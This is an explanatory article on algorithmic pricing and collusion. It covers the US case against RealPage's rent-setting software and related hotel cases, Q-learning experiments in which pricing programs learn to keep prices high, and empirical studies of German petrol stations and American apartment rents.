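# Research on pricing algorithms that collude, and its use in the RealPage debate

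## What RealPage was accused of, and how autonomous collusion differs

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set or recommend prices. Airlines, ride-hailing apps, hotels, online shops and landlords all use it, mostly because software can follow daily shifts in demand faster than a manager can. Algorithmic collusion means that such software holds prices above the level that competition would produce. It can happen in two quite different ways. Competing firms may all enter their data into one vendor's tool and follow its recommendations. Or each firm may run its own program, with its rivals' prices as the only input, and prices may still settle at a high level.

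The US government accused RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents, of linking competing landlords through one tool. The best-known economic experiments, especially those of Emilio Calvano and co-authors (2020), test separate pricing programs with no common vendor and no access to one another's data. People arguing about RealPage still often cite these experiments.

### Competitive and collusive prices

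Suppose that two landlords, A and B, own similar buildings on the same street. Each loses two tenants for every $30 it adds to its own monthly rent, and gains one tenant for every $30 the other adds. If A charges p_A and B charges p_B, the number of apartments A lets is

q_A = 120 − 2(p_A / 30) + (p_B / 30)

and B's formula is the same with the letters swapped. Costs do not depend on the number of tenants, so each landlord simply wants the highest rental income.

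| A's rent | B's rent | A's tenants | A's monthly income | B's monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | $1,200 | 80 | $96,000 | $96,000 |
| $1,800 | $1,800 | 60 | $108,000 | $108,000 |
| $1,350 | $1,800 | 90 | $121,500 | $81,000 |

The competitive price here is $1,200. If B charges that, A earns about $670 less a month if it raises or lowers its own rent by $100, and the same is true for B. Economists call this the Bertrand–Nash price because neither firm can increase its current-period profit by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is $1,800, the rent that would maximise the buildings' joint profit if one owner had both. Any rent above $1,200 is supracompetitive, whatever the cause.

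High rents are hard to hold because each landlord can earn more by undercutting the other. If B charges $1,800, A earns the most that month by charging $1,350, which brings in an extra $13,500. But B can see A's advertised rent. If B drops to $1,200 the next month and A has to follow, A earns $12,000 a month less than it did before cutting its rent, and two such months wipe out the gain. If A expects this, it may well keep its rent at $1,800, and B may reason the same way, though the two have never spoken. Keeping prices high by reacting to each other's prices, without any agreement, is called tacit collusion.

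### Why the law requires an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, outlaws every "contract, combination" or "conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Courts read these words as requiring an agreement. *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a ruling on hotel prices by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes an agreement in the standard terms, including a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Price-fixing between competitors is illegal per se, so if A telephones B and they agree on a rent of $1,800, they have broken the law even if the rent was reasonable or the plan failed. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

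If A and B reach $1,800 by watching each other's listings, Section 1 does not apply. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Judge Carlos Bea (2025), writing for the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, restated the rule that similar conduct is lawful when it comes from observing competitors in an interdependent market, even if the firms know what they are doing. The rule rests partly on the statute's wording and partly on the fact that parallel prices often have innocent causes, such as a rise in everyone's costs. A landlord who declines to cut the rent because a rival would match the cut has made an independent decision on public information. It is also hard to see what a court could order instead, short of telling A to set rents as if B would never respond.

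Conspirators rarely leave a written record, so plaintiffs may prove an agreement with circumstantial evidence. Parallel prices alone are not enough, even though tenants pay the same $1,800 whether or not the landlords agreed on it. The Third Circuit also looks for three "plus factors": a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interest, and evidence that implies a traditional conspiracy. A landlord would be acting against its own interest if it kept apartments empty at $1,800 when cutting the rent would be profitable even after B responded.

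### How RealPage's software worked

RealPage sells three rent-setting products: AI Revenue Management (AIRM), YieldStar and Lease Rent Options (LRO). The fullest official description of the products is in the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), in which the department explained its settlement to the court. It gives the government's view of them.

AIRM and YieldStar drew on records from landlords' property-management systems, including RealPage's own OneSite. These records covered rental applications, new leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and occupancy projections. According to the American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that advocates stronger antitrust enforcement, the data refreshed every night and included the rent tenants actually paid after discounts, when each lease expired, and how many people had visited a building. A competitor browsing advertised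 rents could see almost none of this. RealPage and landlords also collected figures from rival buildings by phone and email, in what the company called market surveys. LRO instead used data the landlord typed in, which could be public or private. The department found that this data had at times included rivals' confidential figures.

RealPage used the data at two stages. In training, it fitted statistical models to many landlords' records. One AIRM model, AI Demand, predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for a unit at a given property. Two AI Supply models predicted whether a tenant whose lease was ending would renew. One made its prediction before the landlord had approved a renewal offer, and the other used the rent in that offer. In daily pricing, called runtime operation in the settlement, the software combined the models' predictions with current data to estimate supply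 and demand at a building. It then compared expected leases with a target for each floor plan and produced a recommended rent for the floor plan and a price for each unit. Where a building had too little history of its own, the software used "surrogate" data from another.

Special rules called guardrails could then override the result. Competitors' data determined a price floor and a price ceiling. According to the government, the software would not recommend a rent below the floor, but it could recommend one above the ceiling. Another guardrail raised the recommended rent once a floor plan had reached its target occupancy.

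The landlord's staff could accept the recommendation, override it, or switch on auto-accept, which put recommended rents into effect without anyone reviewing them. RealPage employed pricing advisers who helped landlords configure the product. According to the American Antitrust Institute's summary, the government alleged that RealPage made it slow and awkward to refuse a recommendation and steered landlords towards auto-accept.

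### The government's theory and RealPage's defence

The Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage on 23 August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. The department made two claims under Section 1. The first was that landlords had agreed to share confidential data through RealPage and to use it in setting rents. The second, the alignment claim, was that by adopting AIRM or YieldStar as RealPage had designed them, landlords had agreed to price in the same way as their competitors. The department also accused RealPage, under Section 2, of monopolising the market for rent-setting software, arguing that a rival vendor could not match its store of data without signing similar contracts. In its September 2026 filing on the property manager Pinnacle, the department restated the alignment claim, arguing that each landlord had agreed with RealPage and that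 the landlords understood the likely effect. As evidence that they understood, it cited talk at RealPage and among landlords of a rising tide lifting all ships. It also described user meetings at which competing landlords discussed pricing strategy.

The two-landlord example shows why private data might matter. Suppose A advertises $1,800 but quietly gives new tenants two months free. B sees only the $1,800, so B does not respond, and A keeps the extra tenants. Secret discounts like this are one of the main ways tacit collusion breaks down. A tool that takes in actual rents every night and adjusts its advice to B accordingly lets B respond to A's discount, even if B's staff never see A's figures.

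RealPage denied breaking the law. It said publicly that landlords set their own rents, can reject any recommendation, and are advised to cut rents as well as raise them. Each landlord signed its own licence, and competitors often buy from the same supplier. Better information can also increase competition. The Third Circuit cites a 2019 model by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker in which more accurate demand forecasts make each seller more tempted to undercut its rivals when customers would pay most. The American Antitrust Institute, which is critical of RealPage, acknowledges evidence that prices fall faster when the market is weak in places where algorithmic pricing is common. The Justice Department closed its criminal investigation without acting against anyone, as Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Settles Its Algorithmic Price-Fixing Case Against RealPage* (2025) notes; the law firm represents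 a defendant in the renters' litigation.

Landlords' freedom to refuse a recommendation is a limited defence, because competitors can all agree to follow advice that binds none of them. Bea made this point even though he ruled for the software vendor, and cited an old case in which car dealers were convicted over a non-binding price list. The freedom to refuse also does not answer the information claim, which concerns what went into the recommendation. The alignment claim had a weakness, though, because an agreement between RealPage and each landlord is not on its face an agreement between the landlords. The department needed a court to accept common knowledge of how the software worked as enough to connect them. The case against RealPage ended before a trial could test that argument.

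### Where the cases stand

The department and RealPage filed their proposed settlement on 24 November 2025. It mainly restricts nonpublic data:

- At runtime, RealPage may not use confidential data from competing properties. There are narrow exceptions, such as old survey data and surrogate data from a different metropolitan area for buildings without enough history.
- In training, such data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from active leases. The three existing AIRM models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and new models may not distinguish areas within the country at all.
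- RealPage may run no new market surveys, and may not host discussions of pricing strategy among landlords.
- If a rent may rise above the ceiling by some percentage, it must be able to fall below the floor by the same percentage, and the landlord chooses the figure. RealPage may not obstruct overrides or reward acceptance.

A monitor chosen by the Justice Department and paid by RealPage checks compliance for three years, a term the department can extend by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and the department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) provides that the judgment is not evidence against any party and decides no issue of fact or law.

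The American Antitrust Institute sent the department detailed objections in February 2026. It reads the settlement as letting RealPage use figures that a landlord collects about its competitors and types in, even at runtime. In a town with a handful of large landlords, this could let most of the forbidden data back in. The department's explanation deals with part of this objection, since RealPage may not pass such figures on to other landlords and must tell its customers that it does not want them. The institute also objected that the wording was ambiguous. The settlement restricts data from properties "unaffiliated" with a "Subject Property". If "Subject Property" means every building RealPage prices, rather than the one it is pricing at the moment, then the data of all its customers stays available. The institute thought the narrower meaning more likely, but wanted it spelled out.

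Its broadest objection was that a vendor can coordinate rents without any private data. The institute argued that RealPage could recommend a 20% rise to everyone, and landlords who guessed that competitors had received the same advice could safely raise rents by 10%. The example above only partly supports this. With both rents 10% above the competitive level, at $1,320, each landlord earns $4,320 a month more than under competition, yet each could gain another $540 by cutting its rent to $1,230 while the other stayed at $1,320. Common advice therefore leaves some temptation to undercut, but so little that a mild fear of retaliation would be enough to hold the higher rents.

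Perlman (2026), in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, reported that the Justice Department told the court the settlement fully resolves its concerns. WSOC-TV, a station in Charlotte, North Carolina, reported that the judge approved the settlement, and a Justice Department (2026) filing of 6 July refers to the judgment as entered.

Renters brought their own class action, which is in a federal court in Tennessee. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists a fund of $359,925,000 for people who rented apartments priced with RealPage's products between October 2018 and November 2025. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlements in October 2026. The settlements are with landlords and property managers, who all deny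 wrongdoing, and do not include RealPage.

State claims against RealPage continue in several courts. In North Carolina, RealPage argued that the federal settlement left the states suing there with nothing to litigate, and the states have asked the judge to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In Tennessee, the judge ruled that the District of Columbia, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington may seek fines and injunctions against RealPage and landlords, but may not claim on behalf of their residents because the renters' settlements bar it, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. In the District's separate suit in its own court, the judge has cancelled the jury trial date of 29 March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

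### Where a shared tool stops being an agreement

There has been no verdict on RealPage, so the clearest guidance comes from a hotel case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*. Hotel guests sued Cendyn, whose GuestRev software recommends room rates, and several casino-hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that used it. The hotels adopted the software one by one between 2004 and about 2014. Each supplied its own confidential prices and occupancy, and a companion tool gathered competitors' public prices. Cendyn advertised that clients accepted 90% of its recommendations. The guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another.

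The plaintiffs had first alleged a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which the vendor is the hub, the hotels are the spokes, and an agreement among the hotels is the rim. They dropped that claim on appeal. Their remaining argument was that the individual licences, taken together, had raised prices, and that the court should therefore assess them under the rule of reason.

The Ninth Circuit rejected it in August 2025. Bea reasoned that a licence obliges the hotel to pay and the vendor to supply software, and that neither duty limits how the hotel competes for guests. Hotels that receive the same advice also still want to compete. Bea compared Cendyn to a market-research firm that tells several hotels what visitors to the Strip like. The hotels may all improve their offers and charge more, but each still wants the others' customers. Higher prices after the purchase do not turn separate contracts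 into a restraint of trade. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*.

Bea acknowledged in a footnote that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information among the licensees. He also left open the case of a firm that gives a vendor binding power over its prices.

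The same vendor lost in July 2026, when the Third Circuit revived a lawsuit by guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels over Cendyn's Rainmaker software. The trial judge had dismissed the case, finding no allegation that the vendor had combined the hotels' data (Holland & Knight, 2026). The Third Circuit read the same complaint as alleging that Rainmaker processed each hotel's private data "along with" its competitors'. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* identifies pooling as the difference between this ruling and the Las Vegas one. That is probably right as a guide for companies, but the Atlantic City guests had also kept their claim that the hotels agreed with one another, while the Las Vegas guests had dropped theirs. Both decisions came at the pleading stage, where judges assume that the plaintiffs' facts are true.

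The government's case against RealPage is closer to the Atlantic City case than to the Las Vegas one, because the government alleged that RealPage used competitors' private data both to train its software and to make daily recommendations. The settlement makes the product more like the one in the Las Vegas case. At runtime, RealPage may now use a landlord's own records and public information, much as GuestRev was said to do.

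### Pooled data, common tools and separate programs

A tool that pools rivals' private data makes every user's price depend partly on what competitors are actually charging. It works only if firms hand over their data, which goes beyond watching the market, and a plaintiff can point to that as part of an agreement. This is what the government alleged against RealPage.

Competitors can use the same vendor's pricing tool without pooling their private data. The tool then advises each competitor using only that competitor's own records and public prices. Under *Gibson*, buying such a tool independently does not violate Section 1, but agreeing with other buyers to follow its advice would. The economic risk is smaller when private data isn't pooled, but it remains because one vendor still writes the pricing rule for all its customers. Several states have begun to legislate on pricing algorithms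 directly.

Separate programs that learn independently share no vendor, data or contract. Landlord A's program tracks landlord B's advertised rent, tries different rents and keeps the profitable ones, and B's program does the same. If both end up at $1,800 without anyone designing or instructing them to, the result is autonomous algorithmic collusion. Current law would treat it the same way it treats two human landlords who reach that rent by watching each other. Calvano and co-authors tested whether programs of this kind collude in this way.

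## How Q-learning programs learn to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pairs of pricing programs compete in a simulated market until their behaviour settled. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that the computer scientist Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. They could not send each other messages and had not been told to collude.

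### The table of values

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can face and a column for each price it can charge. The number in each cell estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation and pricing as well as possible afterwards. In the main experiment, a situation was the pair of prices that the two firms had charged in the previous period. Each firm could choose from 15 prices, so each table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

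After each period the program revises a single cell, the one for the situation it was in and the price it chose:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

- s is the situation and a is the price charged.
- π is the profit the program has just earned.
- s′ is the situation it now faces, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest number in that row.
- δ is the discount factor, here 0.95, so a profit one period away counts for 95% of the same profit today.
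- α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1, which sets how far the new result moves the old estimate. It was 0.15 in the experiment that the authors examined most closely.

Suppose a cell holds 5.60, the program earns 0.32, and the highest number in its next row is 5.80. The new estimate is 0.32 + 0.95 × 5.80 = 5.83, so the cell rises to 0.85 × 5.60 + 0.15 × 5.83, or about 5.63.

This rule can produce retaliation that nobody programmed. The rival's last price is part of the situation, so a program can learn to charge one price after the rival prices high and another after the rival cuts its price. If undercutting tends to lead to situations with poor profits, the low values in those rows reduce the value in the cell for undercutting, and the program stops choosing it.

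The program can only learn about prices it tries, so it sometimes picks one at random. Otherwise, it charges the price with the highest value in the current row. The chance of a random choice in period t is e^(−βt), which starts at 100% and falls over time. With the paper's main setting of β = 0.000004, the program still chooses at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, but only about one time in 55 after a million.

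### The market and the profit gain

Both firms in the simulated market have a cost of 1 per unit and sell similar but not identical products. Firm 1's sales are

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

and firm 2's formula is the same with the prices swapped. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The 15 permitted prices run from just below the first to just above the second.

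Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions. A session ended when it settled, meaning that neither program had changed its preferred price in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods in a row. There was one experiment for each of 10,000 combinations of α and β, and nearly every session settled.

They measured the result by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

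Δ is 0 when the firms earn only competitive profits and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist would. Each firm earns about 0.22 a period at the competitive price and 0.34 at the monopoly price. If both charge 1.78, each earns about 0.32, and Δ is about 0.87. Average Δ was 0.85 in the main experiment and between 0.70 and 0.90 across the whole grid of settings.

Δ fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Part of the fall came because learning became harder: with four firms the table grew to more than 750,000 cells, while the amount of exploration stayed the same. With more exploration, Δ for three firms rose to about 75%. Random swings in demand reduced Δ to between 70% and 80%. The most damaging change was a competitor that entered and left at random, which brought Δ below 60% and made undercutting profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

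High profits could also mean that the programs had learned badly and were missing chances to undercut. The researchers therefore tested programs that should not be able to collude. A short-sighted program, with a low δ, gives little weight to a future price war, so the threat of one should not stop it from undercutting. As δ fell from 0.95 to 0.35, Δ dropped from 85% to 16%. Δ rose slightly at even lower values of δ, which theory does not predict, but it stayed small. Programs with no memory, which cannot respond to a rival's price cut, also earned little extra profit. Up to 12% of Δ in such cases can come from the list of permitted prices, which does not include the exact competitive price.

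### The forced price cut

Once the programs had settled on their prices, the researchers forced one of them to charge less for a single period, then let both continue as they had learned to. The most common price on which both programs settled was 1.78. The table shows the average responses after one program was forced to cut its price to 1.58, with profits calculated from the demand formula.

| Period | Price of the program forced to cut | Rival's price | Profit of the program forced to cut |
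|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |
| Forced cut | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.35 |
| Next period | 1.55 | 1.54 | 0.25 |

The program earns an extra 0.03 from cutting its price but loses 0.07 in the next period, when the rival has lowered its own price by about 13%. Prices then usually recover within five to seven periods. In total, the cut reduces the program's discounted profit by 3% to 4%. With a discount factor of 0.95, total discounted profit is worth 20 periods' profit, so the loss equals 60% to 80% of one period's normal profit. Across all starting prices, the rival's response made the cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

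Calvano and colleagues treat this response as their evidence of collusion. Economists usually call high prices collusive only when a reward-and-punishment scheme supports them. Under such a scheme, a firm that undercuts faces low prices for a time, and then both firms return to high ones. A high price alone might be a mistake, and a firm would soon replace software that kept making it. Here the punishment makes undercutting unprofitable, so a firm has no reason to make its software more aggressive.

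Small forced cuts make it harder to explain the pattern as prices drifting back to normal. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price from 1.78 to only 1.74, both programs charged about 1.55 in the next period, well below the forced price. The researchers also compared each program's learned behaviour with the best possible reply to its rival. In about half the sessions both programs were playing a best reply, and on average a program's profit was only 0.2% below the most it could have earned.

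### Is the learning too slow to matter?

At the midpoint of the grid of settings, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. That would take about eight years for a firm that changed its price every five minutes, and more than 2,300 years for a landlord who changed rents once a day. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) make the fullest criticism on this point in *Artificial Collusion*. They calculated that with a discount factor of 0.95, the first 165 periods account for at least 99.9% of the present value of all profits. A firm that discounts the future this heavily gains almost nothing from collusion that begins hundreds of thousands of periods later.

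During those 165 periods the programs choose almost every price at random. They still earn more than competitive profits, but only because most of the permitted prices are above the competitive price. When den Boer and colleagues centred the permitted prices on the competitive price, random pricing earned 22% less than competitive profits.

The horizon of 165 periods assumes a discount factor of 0.95, but a firm that reprices daily would discount much less from one day to the next. At an annual interest rate of 3.7%, the daily discount factor is about 0.9999 and the horizon is about 84,500 periods, still only a tenth of 850,000. Raising the discount factor also interferes with the learning. In a simplified market with two possible prices, the share of sessions ending in a collusive equilibrium fell towards zero as the discount factor approached 1.

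Calvano and colleagues had already called the time scale an open issue. They pointed out that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms can train software in simulation before using it. To test how well such training carries over, they paired each trained program with a new rival that had trained separately. Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, because each original pair had learned its own way of coordinating. It then regained most of that loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. They also expected methods that update many cells at once to learn faster, and language models have since reached high prices in far fewer periods.

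Den Boer and colleagues were not persuaded by the argument about training. They argued that a simulation cannot teach a program how a firm's real customers respond to prices, and that even the faster recovery falls outside the 165 periods. Their objection is a convincing reason to doubt that firms would profit from this particular program. It does not rule out collusion by faster programs, and they acknowledge that someone could build one that performs well and learns to collude.

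### Would competitors choose the same program?

In the main experiment, both firms run the same program with the same settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment. Den Boer and colleagues asked what would happen if one firm switched to Exp3, a well-known learning rule that favours prices that have earned high profits and ignores the rival's past prices. They scored each firm on a scale like Δ, but counted discounted profit from the first period on. With a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learning firms scored 0.49 each. When one firm switched to Exp3, it scored 0.62 and its Q-learning rival scored 0.26. A firm choosing its own software would therefore have good reason to avoid Q-learning unless it knew that its competitor was also committed to it.

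The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that so much synchronisation "suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement". That is plausible for the exact set-up, but competitors could also get similar programs by buying a popular product. Calvano and colleagues had listed competition between different kinds of program as an open question.

The same critics also questioned the forced-cut test. In their two-price market, they constructed a pair of strategies that are not in equilibrium but still produce a price cut, a low-price response and a recovery. One of the two firms never retaliates, so its rival could earn 9% more by undercutting it permanently. The price pattern alone therefore does not prove that a threat of punishment is keeping prices high. But the best-reply check would have detected the rival's possible gain, and the average shortfall of 0.2% in the original experiment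 suggests that few of its sessions were like this.

The two-price market also gave less uniform results than the original. Both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time, but only about 43% of sessions ended in an equilibrium with some form of punishment, so some of the high prices must have had a cause other than punishment.

### How the result depends on the learning method

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, identified one such cause. The Q-learning programs described so far learn only from the price they actually charged, which Asker and colleagues call asynchronous learning. A program that knows the demand curve and sees its rival's price can also work out what every other price would have earned and update all those values at once, which they call synchronous learning.

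The comparisons of synchronous and asynchronous programs used a market where the products are identical, the cost is 2 and the monopoly price is 10. In the first comparison, the programs had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, so they could not collude by punishing each other. The synchronous programs soon settled at a competitive price of 2.13, while the asynchronous ones settled at a median of 8.34.

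These programs start with estimates of what each price will earn that are far too high. Each price they try earns less than estimated, so they lower its estimate and switch to another. A price does especially badly when the rival is cheaper, because the program then sells nothing. Eventually both programs choose the same high price at the same time, and each earns more than its current estimate for any other price. They stay at that price, so neither learns that a slightly lower one would win the whole market.

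This seems to conflict with the finding that short-sighted programs price almost competitively. Exploration probably explains part of the difference, since the programs that settled at 8.34 never chose prices at random. When Asker and colleagues added random choices, the median fell, reaching 4.15 at the highest rate they tried.

They then gave the programs a memory of the last prices and a discount factor of 0.95. With two firms, the asynchronous programs now reached the monopoly price of 10 and the synchronous ones settled at a median of 6.25, so better learning reduced the problem without removing it. With three firms, the synchronous median was 3.34, not far above the highest competitive price of 2.51. Telling the two-firm asynchronous programs that customers buy less at higher prices lowered their median from 10 to 7.50.

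A regulator inspecting pricing software would thus need to know how it learns as well as what its owner told it to do. Asker and colleagues also found that, in the market where nobody weighs the future, a firm never does worse by choosing the cruder learner, whatever its rival uses. That weakens the argument that competition between programs would drive out the ones that keep prices high. The result with Exp3 supports that argument, so whether competition would do this seems to depend on which alternatives a firm considers.

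### Changing costs and alternating moves

In the original experiment, costs never change, so a lower price from a rival is always either exploration or undercutting. In a real market, it may mean that the rival's costs have fallen. Calvano and colleagues warned that a program might then struggle to tell when to retaliate, but they left lasting changes in one firm's costs to later research. Fixed cost differences, which they did test, had a limited effect on collusion. Δ was still 71% when one firm's cost was a quarter of the other's.

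The two firms in the original experiment also set their prices at the same time. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, studied a market in which firms take turns instead, and found that Q-learning programs can settle on collusive prices when they have few prices to choose from. As the number of available prices grew, the programs more often settled into price cycles that were still above the competitive level.

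### What the experiment contributes to the RealPage dispute

Calder-Wang and Kim, whose study of apartment rents is part of the debate over RealPage, cite the paper by Calvano and colleagues for the concern that AI-based pricing systems may learn to collude instead of competing. In later slides, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) list the paper among theoretical work on the effects of algorithmic pricing. That is a fair use of the paper, because its experiment shows that the concern is coherent.

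Commentary on the RealPage case has sometimes discussed the two kinds of collusion together. *Algorithmic Collusion in the Housing Market* (Bortolotti, 2023) appeared on the website ProMarket in a series on how algorithms can help competitors reach high prices "without active human assistance". Its case study was the renters' lawsuit against RealPage, which concerned a shared tool.

The lawsuits rest on RealPage's use of private data, as McQuade (2025) notes in the *Iowa Law Review*, and the American Antitrust Institute reads the government's complaint as describing an "algorithmic cartel manager". Calvano's simulated market has no private data and no such manager. In a separate policy article, Calvano and colleagues distinguish the risk they study from uses of algorithms that help firms collude but raise no new antitrust issue.

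The experiment is also weak evidence about RealPage for technical reasons. RealPage's software relied on statistical forecasts and, as far as the official description shows, did not learn by trying rents at random and recording how rivals responded. The simulation had only two to four firms, so it does not establish what would happen in a city with many landlords.

In court, the experiment could help the defence. It shows that prices can stay high without an agreement, so a landlord could cite it to argue that high rents among RealPage's customers do not prove an agreement. The plaintiffs' case depends on what landlords gave RealPage and what they understood about its use, which the experiment does not address. The experiment matters more to lawmakers, because Section 1 does not cover high prices that arise without an agreement.

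## What happened to prices at German petrol stations and in American apartments

Researchers who simulate a market know which program each firm uses and can calculate the competitive price, but they rarely know either in a real market. Economists who studied German petrol stations had to work out which stations used pricing software. Economists who studied American apartments knew which landlords used such software and which product each had, but had to work out whether the rents were competitive.

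### Finding the software in the price data

German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public database since 2013. Learning-based pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, according to the trade press. One product, Pricecast Fuel from the Danish company a2i Systems, sets a price based on past sales, rivals' prices and the weather, then uses the resulting sales to adjust its next calculation.

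No public list shows which stations bought such software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for signs of it in the prices. Two of the authors, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in an article that is also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team tracked four markers at each station:

- how many times a day it changed its price
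- how quickly it responded when a rival changed price
- how strongly its price reacted to changes in the cost of crude oil
- how strongly its price reacted to local weather

For each marker, the researchers tested every week as a possible date for a sudden, lasting change in the station's behaviour, and kept the week where assuming a change most improved the statistical fit. Because a single break could have many causes, such as a new manager, they counted a station as using a pricing algorithm only if at least two markers showed breaks within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

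Comparing the margins of users and other stations would still be misleading. An able manager might buy the software and also raise profits in other ways, and the whole increase would then be attributed to the software. To avoid this, the researchers used what economists call an instrument, which is something that makes a station more likely to adopt the software but has no other connection with its margins. Their instrument was the share of a brand's stations that had adopted. Brands had helped their stations pay for earlier technology, such as electronic payment, so a station whose head office backed the software was more likely to get it, whoever the manager was. The researchers then estimated the effect of adoption using only the differences in adoption that the brand's behaviour could explain.

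This works only if head offices did not change anything else that affected margins at the same time. If a brand introduced the software along with a less aggressive pricing policy, the software's effect would look larger than it was. As a check, Assad, Clark and colleagues used the quality of local broadband instead in a 2021 draft, because the software needs a constant connection. The estimated effects were similar, though somewhat larger.

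### Margins rose only where competitors all adopted

Adopting the pricing software raised margins by about 15% on average, but stations with no local rival saw no measurable increase. That difference is the main evidence that the software affected competition. If it had only improved predictions of demand or wholesale costs, stations with no local rival should have benefited too.

In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted algorithmic pricing, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. In two-station markets, the 2021 draft found no change when one station adopted and a 38% rise when both did. That rise was 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. The average effect on margins ranged from 9% to 15% across versions of the paper, while the researchers revised their markers of adoption, but every version found this difference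 between one adopter and two.

Margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted pricing programs, and Assad and colleagues inferred from the delay that the programs had been learning to collude tacitly. Programs that were simply bad at competing should have raised margins from the start. Each station also became more likely to cut its price immediately after the other did, but no quicker to follow a price rise. The more expensive station became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

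This fits the reward-and-punishment schemes that Calvano's Q-learning programs learned. But those programs would have needed years rather than one year, so the German software cannot have learned in quite the same way. Pricecast Fuel trained on historical data before it set any prices, which may explain some of the difference. The evidence on timing is fairly thin, because the 2021 draft's data ended in December 2018, and a typical station that adopted the software in mid-2017 contributed only about six months of higher margins.

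High prices can also come from fast software that has not learned to collude. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, modelled online retailers whose software automatically responds to rivals' prices, and found that simple algorithms of this kind can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium. A retailer gains little from a price cut if its rival's software matches the cut within minutes. The German stations' quick response to price cuts fits this explanation as well as it fits collusion. The delay of a year fits it less well, since a simple matching rule would raise prices from its first day.

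### One vendor or many

The researchers may have misidentified some of the users. One of their markers was a faster response to rivals, which two stations might also develop without any software while learning to avoid price wars. In an early draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) noted that a station without software might also look like a user because it was keeping up with a rival that had it. They thought this unlikely to be common, because they found many two-station markets where only one station appeared to have adopted the software.

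The data also do not show whose software a station used. According to the 2020 draft, a2i offered its product to several brands in Germany, and the British company Kalibrate sold a similar one. If two competing stations both used a2i, their higher margins might have come from a shared pricing tool. If they used different products, or versions that learned separately, the result would be much closer to autonomous algorithmic collusion. Harrington (2024), who studies pricing software sold by outside vendors, discusses the German results as evidence about a2i's product, while other economists cite them alongside Calvano's experiment. The data are compatible with both readings, and Clark and Ershov suggested that competition authorities conduct a census of petrol-pricing software to find out which is right. They also said they knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of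 the software firms or petrol brands.

### Efficient rents and coordinated rents

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) used conference surveys, press releases and company web pages to establish when each property manager had adopted pricing software, and which product. They matched this to yearly asking rents and occupancy for about 37,000 apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas between 2005 and 2019. By 2019, a quarter of the buildings used such software. Until RealPage bought LRO in December 2017, nearly all the buildings with pricing software used either RealPage's YieldStar or LRO, which belonged to a competitor, Rainmaker.

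Software can raise rents without weakening competition. A landlord who is slow to notice strong demand charges too little, and software corrects the mistake. Calder-Wang and Kim call this responsive pricing. Under coordinated pricing, the software recommends rents that maximise its users' joint profit, as if one owner had all their buildings. The two should leave different patterns:

| Comparison | Responsive pricing, weak market | Responsive pricing, strong market | Coordinated pricing |
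|---|---|---|---|
| Users compared with non-users nearby | Lower rents, fewer vacancies | Higher rents, more vacancies | Equal or higher rents, more vacancies |
| Users in areas where more buildings have the software | Lower rents, more vacancies | Higher rents, fewer vacancies | Higher rents, more vacancies |

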